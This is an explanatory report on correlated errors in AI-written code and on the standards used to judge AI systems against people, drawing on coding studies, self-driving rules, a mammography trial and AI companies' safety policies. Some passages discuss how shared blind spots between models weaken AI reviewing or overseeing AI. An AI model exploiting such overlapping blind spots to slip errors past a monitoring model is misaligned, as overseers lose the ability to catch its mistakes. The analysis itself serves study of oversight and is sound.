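Asking the assistant to check its own code is a simple way to catch more errors. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that models can identify flaws in code they have just written but don't routinely check it before answering. Mousavi and colleagues returned to the saved conversations from their experiment and asked Copilot to review the code and improve its security. In the secure-connection task, it corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified security protocols and 42% of the missing server-name checks. It did much worse on the Gmail task, failing to mention several kinds of flaw.

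During the experiment, only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked for a second check, and Copilot corrected code that had accepted any certificate. The other asked for a security review, received advice that included storing credentials securely, and left the code unchanged.

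## When the same error appears in many places

Suppose 50 companies have a faulty password check in their software. If each check has a different fault, an attacker has to find 50 faults to break into all the companies. If they all copied the same faulty check, the attacker has to find only one. The error rate is the same in both cases, so comparing the error rates of people and AI assistants doesn't show this difference.

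Correlated errors are errors that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. They can arise because many people use one source, because different sources fail on the same question, or because a checker has the same blind spot as the author. All three happen with people as well as with AI.

### What correlation does to the number of errors

Suppose people use a source n times, and each use has a probability p of being wrong. Let ρ be the correlation between any two uses, from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (always right or wrong together). The expected number of errors is np whatever ρ is, but the variance, which describes how widely the number can swing, depends heavily on ρ. Each use contributes p(1−p) to it, and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of uses adds ρp(1−p):

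variance = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]

The standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance. The effective number of independent cases, n / [1 + (n−1)ρ], is the number of unrelated uses whose error rate would vary as much. The table shows both for 1,000 uses and an error rate of 5%.

| Correlation ρ | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance that another use is wrong if one is | Effective number of independent cases |
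|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 | 6% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 | 14.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 218 | 100% | 1 |

Even if the correlation between errors in different uses is only 0.1, the error rate over 1,000 uses is about as unpredictable as the rate over 10 independent uses. More uses would hardly help, because the effective number of independent uses can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 10 here.

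The number of errors per month can have a standard deviation of 69 around an average of 50, even though it can't fall below zero. This happens, for example, when a shared fault makes 14.5% of the answers wrong in about a third of all months, causing 145 errors in each, and the other months have none. A team that can repair 100 errors a month would easily keep up if the errors were independent, but it would fall behind in every month with the shared fault.

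If each error does the same harm regardless of the others, correlation doesn't change the expected harm. Correlation matters when errors do more harm together, as they do for the overloaded team and the companies with the same password check.

### One source with many users

Popular forum answers can spread an error widely. In *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!*, Lundblad (2019) describes learning that his 2010 answer was the most copied snippet on Stack Overflow, and admits that it has a bug. The code turns a number of bytes into readable text such as "123.5 MB", so the bug probably did little damage. The empty certificate check that Fischer and colleagues matched to code in 180,388 Android apps was far more dangerous.

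Most snippets don't spread like this. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018) searched about 130,000 GitHub projects for 100 outdated snippets and found possible copies of only 30, in 68 projects. Some of those projects had contained the code all along. The paper found no strong evidence that outdated snippets spread to GitHub. The correlation between forum users' errors therefore depends a lot on which answers they use.

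People who ask an assistant the same coding question usually get similar but not identical code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of C++ programs from 12 models on a scale where 1 means identical. Programs from the same model averaged 0.76, and programs from different models averaged 0.55. Similar programs can share a mistake, and some mistakes recur exactly. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, some invented package names came back in all ten repetitions.

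An assistant's errors may also be correlated across different questions. A model that tends to leave out certificate checks could do so in both a mail program and a payment page, whereas forum answers on those topics probably have different authors. But none of these studies measured ρ among real users of a forum or an assistant, so it is unclear which group has the higher ρ.

### Programmers who failed on the same inputs

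Authors can make the same mistake without copying from each other. The classic evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at once, so the majority should be very reliable.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to students at two American universities, who wrote 27 programs without discussing the task with each other. The programs had to analyse radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more and compared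 the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

In some pairs of programs, the failures were almost perfectly linked. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on every one of those tests. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. A shared teacher can't explain the overlap, because the programmers studied on opposite sides of the country.

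About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would always give the same result as comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic, but rounding made it fail in borderline cases. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves the common misconceptions.

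The experiment used one problem, and the programmers were students who each wrote at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment shows that calculations that assume versions fail independently can greatly overstate their combined reliability, but not that using several versions is useless.

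### The same experiment with AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding agents and asked for a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
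| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Tests on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected with independent failures | about 126 | about 115 |

Joint failures among the AI programs were 3.7 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, compared with ten times for the students. The count treats a test that two programs failed like a test that a dozen failed, so the lower ratio doesn't show that the AI programs were more independent. The correlations reported by Ron and colleagues imply that 16 of the 48 programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The agents' shared failures were rarer than the students', but each one involved more programs. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen discussions of it in training.

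Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be enormous even though a small one would contain them.

Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in a million tests, and the average group of three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. Voting removed nearly all the isolated errors, including those of one program that failed more than 10,000 times, but could not remove an error that most of a group shared.

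Nogueira and colleagues found much the same on 224 programming-contest problems. About 66% of pairs of AI-written programs failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance, and about 72% did so on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, that figure was only 24%. Asking for the code in a different style made almost no difference.

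### Wrong answers that different models share

Multiple-choice tests can show whether models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

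Random choice is a weak baseline here because a good exam writer includes tempting wrong options, which would attract people as well. Kim and colleagues didn't give the questions to people, so although the gap is evidence that models are far from independent of each other, it isn't evidence that they are more alike than people are.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that takes accuracy into account. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure is

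κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The similarity score is 0 when two models agree only as often as unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and 1 when they always agree. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more wrong answers. This may be because better models get only the hardest questions wrong, but Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty.

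The trend may be different for code. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. But they measured whether programs failed the same tests, not whether models chose the same wrong option, and most of their models were small or old. It is too early to say whether the strongest coding models of late 2026 share more or fewer errors than their predecessors.

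Shared errors limit how accurate a vote among models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models got 160 of about 12,000 questions wrong, so no vote among them could have answered those questions correctly.

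Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number of cases to nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Kohli's nine models provided about as much evidence as two independent votes, and adding more similar models could raise that to only about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any group of AI judges whose errors are positively correlated. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since the correlation was 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies.

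Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on these tasks. The comparison with models favours people in two ways. Kohli used the majority human opinion as the standard, so an interpretation that models share but most people don't counts as a shared error. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing labels at random from the pool for each question, which ignores any habits that individuals show across questions. People may well be more independent than models, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

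### What a second model adds

Suppose a user asks two models the same questions and investigates whenever they disagree. Each model is wrong 5% of the time, so the first makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers. The second can reveal an error only if it answers that question correctly. The chance that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1−p), where p is each model's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

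| Correlation between the two models' errors | Questions that both get wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 86% |
| 0.45 | 24 | 52% |
| 1 | 50 | 0% |

These figures are slightly pessimistic, because two models that are both wrong may give different answers, and the user would then investigate. But a disagreement doesn't show which model is right. When only one of two equally accurate models is wrong, the first model is right about half the time.

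A second model can also review the first one's work instead of answering separately. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using different models. Planted errors are also a poor test of shared blind spots, because Claude didn't make them itself.

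*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested code review on mistakes the models had made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions and could rewrite them, without running any code.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
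|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong solutions, so a model reviewing its own work doesn't necessarily miss the same errors again. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's ten wrong solutions than Claude did, and it broke 13 correct ones. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model. No pair did better than Claude working alone, which cost about half as much as having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts.

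For a user who already has the best available model, a review by a weaker one could therefore do more harm than good if the reviewer is allowed to change the code. It would be safer if the reviewer only pointed out possible errors, which were then checked some other way, such as with a test. Xiang and colleagues' reviewers couldn't run tests, which would probably have exposed some of the damage.

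Tests have the same problem if they repeat the author's misunderstanding. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs by five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, and tests written independently of the code caught 25%. A model that sees the code may assume its behaviour is correct and write a test that confirms the mistake. Both rates are low partly because the researchers kept the faults that were hardest to detect. But asking for the tests before the code takes no extra work, and in this experiment it caught nearly twice as many faults.

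### People, tests and forum answers as checks

A person who checks an assistant's code brings different experience and may know things about the project that the assistant doesn't, so their errors should be less correlated with the assistant's, but not independent. In Hamer and colleagues' pairs of human and AI snippets, the flaws had a correlation of 0.45. If a reviewer's blind spots overlapped with the assistant's that much, the reviewer could catch only about half of the assistant's errors, even with full attention. A reviewer who reads the assistant's explanation first may also adopt its misunderstanding, which would raise the correlation further.

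A test is most independent when its expected result comes from somewhere other than the code's author. Suppose an assistant writes a program to calculate sales tax and misreads the rule for discounts. If it also writes the tests, they may contain the same mistake and pass. Comparing the program's results with last year's correct invoices will reveal the error.

A forum answer may not independently confirm what an AI assistant says. If the answer was in the model's training data, the assistant may agree with it because it learned the answer there, and the user is then counting one source twice. A recent answer may also be AI-written. The official documentation is probably in the training data too, but it is still the better check because its authors decide how the software is supposed to work and usually revise the documentation when the software changes.

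### When one correction can fix many errors

Shared errors also have an advantage, because someone only has to discover them once. Suppose 50 users have the same faulty code and each has a 5% chance of noticing. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If that person's report leads to a correction that reaches everyone, all 50 copies are fixed. If each user instead had a different fault and the same 5% chance of noticing it, they would find only 2.5 of the 50 faults on average.

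The first condition, that users notice independently, fails for some of the worst flaws. A missing security check may cause no visible trouble for anyone, so the chance of a report stays low however many people use the code.

The second condition, that the correction reaches everyone, fails for most pasted code, as Verdi and colleagues and Jallow and colleagues found on GitHub. But an assistant's supplier can retrain the model, change its instructions or add a scan, and everyone who asks after that may get safer code. An edit to a forum answer protects only future readers of that page, while an improved model may avoid the same mistake on thousands of different questions.

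Neither correction changes code that people have already accepted. That code stays in place just as a pasted snippet does, and it may be harder to find. Researchers can search public projects for copies of a known snippet, but an assistant may have written the same flaw in 50 different ways. If the assistant had instead called a function from a well-maintained library, its maintainers could fix the function once, and every program that installs the update would get the correction.

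A central change can also introduce a weakness, since a newer model can be less secure than the old one, as in Surikov's tests. If a supplier switches all its users to such a model, they all get the weakness on the same day. This can't happen on a forum, because nobody can rewrite all of its answers overnight.

Whether the benefit of central correction outweighs the risk of simultaneous failure depends on how much more damage the failures do when they happen together. Suppose it takes 10 hours to find a fault and one hour to repair each affected program. Fixing 50 programs that each have a different fault would take 550 hours, while fixing 50 that share one fault would take 60, a saving of 490 hours. If there is a 10% chance that all 50 programs fail together before anyone finds the shared fault, the saving outweighs the risk as long as the joint failure does less than 4,900 hours more damage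 than 50 separate failures would.

A wrong date format in 50 internal reports would stay well below that limit, so the shared error is preferable there. A flaw that lets one attacker into 50 pharmacies' prescription systems on the same day could easily exceed it, because the pharmacies couldn't send their patients to each other. For such systems, an assistant with a slightly lower error rate than the people it replaces could still be riskier if its errors are much more correlated than theirs.

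## Setting the standard an assistant must meet

Even with good figures for both people and the assistant, somebody has to decide how good the assistant must be. The standard could be the average person, a careful and competent person, the best person available, the whole existing process with its checks, or a fixed limit that doesn't depend on human performance. The same assistant can meet some of these standards and fail others.

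A hypothetical company maintains login systems. Its average developer leaves security flaws in 100 of every 1,000 changes, a careful and competent developer leaves them in 60, and its best developer leaves them in 30. Reviewers catch 80% of the average developer's flawed changes, so 20 reach users. The company's insurer will accept no more than 5. The assistant leaves flaws in 50 changes, and if reviewers catch 80% of those too, 10 reach users.

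| Standard | Flaws allowed per 1,000 changes | Assistant's flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average developer | 100 before review | 50 | Pass |
| Careful and competent developer | 60 before review | 50 | Pass |
| Best developer available | 30 before review | 50 | Fail |
| Whole existing process | 20 after review | 10 | Pass |
| Fixed limit | 5 after review | 10 | Fail |

If reviewers caught only half of the assistant's flaws, 25 would reach users, and the assistant would also fail against the existing process.

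### The case for each level

An assistant that beats the average developer reduces errors if it takes over work from developers at random, and the average is the easiest level to measure. But the average includes work that people did when they were tired or careless, which few employers would accept as a standard. An assistant that only matches the average also makes things worse for anyone who would otherwise have had a good developer. Supporters can reply that permitting an assistant doesn't oblige anyone to use it, which is a fair answer for a programmer choosing a tool but not for a bank's customers, who have no say in how the bank's software is written.

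If an assistant must be as reliable as a careful and competent person, its errors can't be excused on the grounds that many people are careless. British law already judges human drivers by this standard. However, nobody can look up the error rate of careful and competent people, because they aren't a defined group with records. A company can choose a group to represent them, such as the developers it trusts to approve other people's changes, and measure that group's error rate.

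Using an assistant is hard to justify when an error could do serious harm and a better person is available. But if the company's best developer has time for only 100 of the 1,000 changes, requiring the assistant to match her on all of them leaves the other 900 to colleagues who do worse than the assistant. Her level makes sense as the standard for the 100 changes she would have written herself.

Comparing the assistant with the existing process is the best way to judge whether a switch would make users worse off, because that process is what they get now. But it sets a low standard if the company hardly reviews anything. The company could respond that replacing a bad process with an equally bad one harms nobody.

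Even so, the code may be unfit for use, which is the main reason to set a fixed limit. A fixed limit also doesn't loosen when people get worse at the task. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), on AI companies' policies for severe risks, recommends that each company define the maximum risk it will accept and add a safety margin in case dangerous capabilities appear unexpectedly.

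The limit is hard to choose. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that there are no clear methods yet for defining acceptable levels of risk from AI. A fixed limit can also leave users worse off, as in the example, where rejecting the assistant leaves them with 20 flaws instead of 10. The company can avoid this by applying the limit to its developers as well. If neither they nor the assistant can meet it, the company can use the better of the two while it improves the process.

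### Careful and competent drivers

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to ensure that the vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads are safer with the vehicles than they would otherwise be.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on a draft of these principles, describes three possible standards proposed by the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest.

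The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Suppose careful drivers drive 90% of all miles and crash once per million miles, while drunk or distracted drivers drive the other 10% and crash ten times as often. The average is then 1.9 crashes per million miles. A self-driving vehicle that crashed 1.5 times per million miles would crash less often than the average driver but 50% more often than a careful one. Replacing drunk or distracted drivers with it would prevent most of their crashes, but replacing only careful drivers would add crashes.

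Britain chose the careful driver as its standard, so a self-driving vehicle can't qualify merely because alcohol can't impair it. Under the draft principles, any human data used for comparison should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

The government proposes to recognise such a driver by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards. It decided against a numerical target because it expects early deployments in Britain to be too small to show reliably whether a vehicle has, say, 20% fewer collisions than human drivers, and because collision figures would arrive only after it had authorised the vehicle. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping systems: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

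Waymo, which operates self-driving vehicles in the United States, has reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The British government treats this as evidence that the vehicles outperform an average driver. They would also outperform a careful driver in the same conditions, unless careful drivers have less than 15% of the average rate of such crashes. The consultation also mentions an operator, apparently Waymo, that compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who doesn't get distracted or tired. That comparison is closer to the British standard, but nobody can observe such a driver, so the result depends on assumptions about factors such as reaction times.

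Some respondents thought the "careful and competent" standard was not ambitious enough, and research by DG Cities suggested that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The government rejected a higher standard, mainly because nobody had defined one and because extra requirements would probably delay vehicles that make roads safer. BIBA (2026), an association of insurance brokers, expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

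The government expects that meeting the first aim will achieve the second, but they are separate tests. A fleet of very careful vehicles could still increase collisions if people travelled much more or switched from trains. The second aim uses a counterfactual baseline, comparing the whole country with how it would have been without the vehicles.

### Two radiologists

In Swedish breast screening, the existing practice was for two radiologists to read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this whole process with AI-supported reading, in which an AI system sorted the examinations into those read by one radiologist and those read by two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the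 two processes.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

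This baseline makes the trial directly relevant to whether Sweden should switch. The trial doesn't show that AI alone reads mammograms better than a radiologist, because radiologists took part in both groups. It is also weaker evidence for countries where only one radiologist reads each image.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes other trials that used different baselines. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each image, AI support raised the detection rate by 13.8%. In another trial, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met that trial's standard for non-inferiority. In the Swedish trial, radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support. The review calculates a combined increase of 13% but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

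### Marginal risk

A coding assistant that finds security flaws for developers can also find them for attackers. For dangers like this, the usual measure is marginal risk, the harm that a system adds beyond what existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the system − expected harm without it

If an attacker can get the same help from a manual, an assistant prevents little harm by refusing to give it. But existing tools keep improving, so the amount of harm a refusal prevents depends on which tools count as existing. In the next table, a hypothetical attacker finds 60 flaws a year with the tools of 2021, and each new AI model adds 5.

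| Tools available | Flaws found per year | Added since the previous model | Added since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 60 | | |
| First model | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| Second model | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Third model | 75 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth model | 80 | 5 | 20 |

Suppose a regulator allows an increase of up to 5 flaws. If it compares each model with the previous one, it approves all four, and attackers end up finding a third more flaws than in 2021, though no one ever decided that this total was acceptable. If the regulator always compares with 2021, it approves only the first model.

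The fixed 2021 baseline, by contrast, exaggerates what refusing a new model would achieve, and the exaggeration grows as AI spreads. Once the third model is in general use, refusing the fourth prevents 5 flaws a year, but a comparison with 2021 puts the figure at 20.

### Baselines in AI companies' policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on risks such as AI-assisted attacks that kill thousands of people, combines both kinds of baseline. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI research, the "High" level depends on how much a model adds to what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, and both dates stay fixed as AI spreads.

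OpenAI's baseline for deciding which safeguards are sufficient can move, because the company also considers the risk from other companies' models. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reports that this clause drew criticism.

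Staying more protective than a rival is a weak condition. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 80%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 81%, letting through 19 times as many dangerous requests, and still be more protective. If a worse rival appeared, OpenAI could lower its rate again. The condition on overall risk could prevent this, but only if OpenAI adds up the increases in risk from a fixed starting point, which the framework doesn't specify.

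This wording dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI was still applying it in September, and its *Path to Astra* names Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the level above "High".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more openly on what other companies do. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that commitment included a promise to pause if the company couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that a careful company that pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to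 set the pace. The July 2026 version therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

Some baselines in Anthropic's policy remain fixed. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its present protections against help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. Its threshold for new types of weapon compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

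Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable if rivals would fill the gap. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, so outsiders should ask for evidence in each case. A company can stop without waiting for its rivals. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

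The same drift can affect a team that upgrades its coding assistant. If the team tolerates a flaw rate one percentage point higher with each upgrade, the rate can rise from 5% to 10% in five upgrades. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. The team can guard against it by keeping the results of people who did an old set of tasks without AI. It can then also test every new model on those tasks and compare the results to see how far the standard has fallen.

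### Whether "no worse than people" is enough

The best reason to accept an assistant that is no worse than people is that refusing it leaves at least as many errors in place. Waiting for a better one can also let more errors through. Suppose the current process lets through 100 serious flaws a year, an assistant available today would let through 80, and one due in two years would let through 40. A company that waits will have 40 more flaws over those two years than one that uses today's assistant and upgrades later. Waiting makes sense if switching twice is expensive, if early errors could do permanent damage, or if today's assistant might let through more than 100 flaws a year. A limited trial can help with the last concern.

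Scale is a serious objection to the principle, because an assistant that matches people's error rate can still cause more errors in total, or many at once. But the principle still holds if it means the assistant should do no more total harm than people would have done.

Even at equal error rates, victims of AI errors are worse off than victims of human errors if only the second group receives compensation. A company can sue a careless contractor but not an assistant, and the supplier's contract may exclude damages. The main remedy is to decide who pays. For self-driving vehicles, Britain plans to make a regulated body responsible for compliance with the safety principles. A company that uses AI-written code could accept responsibility for it in its contracts with customers.

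Customers usually haven't consented to AI-written code, but they haven't consented to the human developers' habits either, so lack of consent alone doesn't justify a stricter standard for AI. Consent matters more when the assistant introduces a new kind of risk or moves an old risk onto someone else. People may also want an assistant to do better than the average human. In workshops for the British government, participants accepted the "careful and competent driver" as a standard more readily once they understood that it meant better than average.

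The people who benefit from an assistant may not be the people harmed by its errors. Suppose an assistant saves a company's developers 1,000 hours a year and its extra failures waste 100 hours of customers' time. That is a net saving of 900 hours, but the customers are worse off. The "no worse than people" standard should therefore apply to the customers separately, unless the company compensates them.

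Where errors are easy to reverse and fall on the person who chose the assistant, matching human reliability seems good enough. In a payment system or a pharmacy, that standard leaves no margin for shared failures or measurement errors, so it is reasonable to require that the assistant either be clearly more reliable than people or match them and also meet a fixed limit.

### Fixing the margin before the results

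No study can show that two error rates are exactly equal, so "no worse" needs a non-inferiority margin. The Swedish trial's protocol set this margin at 20%, meaning AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the rate with standard reading.

The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper end was below 1.20, the limit set by a 20% margin. With a 15% margin, the same data would have been inconclusive, so anyone who chose the margin after seeing the results could have decided whether AI-supported reading passed. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

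A margin expressed as a percentage can be hard to judge. Here, 20% of 1.76 per 1,000 is about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether that risk was acceptable depends on what screening could gain in return, such as radiologists' time. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44.2%.

The company with the login systems could start from the benefit of its current review process, which reduces the flaws that reach users from 100 to 20 per 1,000 changes and so prevents 80. If the company wants to keep at least 90% of that benefit, it can tolerate 8 more flaws per 1,000 changes. It should then check whether the time the assistant saves justifies those flaws. Suppose the assistant saves half an hour per change, or 500 hours per 1,000 changes, and each flaw takes up 50 hours of the company's and its customers' time. The time saved would then offset 10 more flaws. The company sets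 its margin at 8, the stricter of the two limits.

Before the test, the company should also write down how it will count flaws and what it will do if the result is inconclusive. Suppose reviewers catch fewer of the assistant's flaws than the company hoped, and 22 flaws per 1,000 changes reach users, compared with 20 under the existing process. With 6,000 changes on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 fewer flaws per 1,000 changes to 7 more, and the assistant passes. With 3,000, it runs from about 5 fewer to 9 more. The company then hasn't shown that the assistant is good enough, and it shouldn't raise the margin to 10 to get a pass.

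### When a better average hides a worse result

An assistant can improve the average and still make things worse for one group. In this invented test, most of the requests concern Python.

| | Requests | Flaws, people | Flaws, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 900 | 45 | 27 |
| Java | 100 | 5 | 12 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 50 | 39 |

The assistant has 22% fewer flaws overall but more than twice as many in Java. If the Java programs serve different customers, those customers get software with more flaws despite the overall improvement. The company could use the assistant only for Python. The company should choose which groups to check before the test, because if it checks enough of them afterwards, some will seem worse by chance.

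In the Swedish trial, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, but it did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that for women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity rose from 60% to 71.1%. This gain was larger than average, but sensitivity for these women with AI was still lower than for women overall without it (73.8%). The new process is better for them than the old one, but it would fail a fixed minimum of 75%.

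Under Britain's draft driving principles, self-driving vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. A single overall crash rate can't show how the risk changes for each group. Waymo gives separate figures, claiming 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists, so by its figures both groups are safer.

An average can also hide a rare but severe error. If one of the assistant's 39 flaws exposes every customer's password and none of the 50 human flaws does, the assistant may well do more harm. The company can set a separate limit for such errors, but an ordinary test is too small to confirm that the assistant meets it. If 1,000 changes contain no severe flaw, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3 in 1,000. To show that the assistant meets a limit of one in 10,000, the company would need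 about 30,000 changes without a severe flaw. It would need just as many to show that its developers meet it.

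## Deciding how much review AI output needs

A standard limits how many flaws may reach users, and a team meets it largely through review. In this invented case, a team adopts an assistant and its reviewers have to keep up. All the numbers in the table are assumptions.

| Assumption | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted per month | 200 | 400 |
| Share of changes with a flaw | 6% | 5% |
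| Share of flawed changes that review catches | 60% | 40% |
| Reviewers' time per month | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Features delivered per month | 20 | 26 |
| Work lost per escaped flaw | 10 hours | 10 hours |

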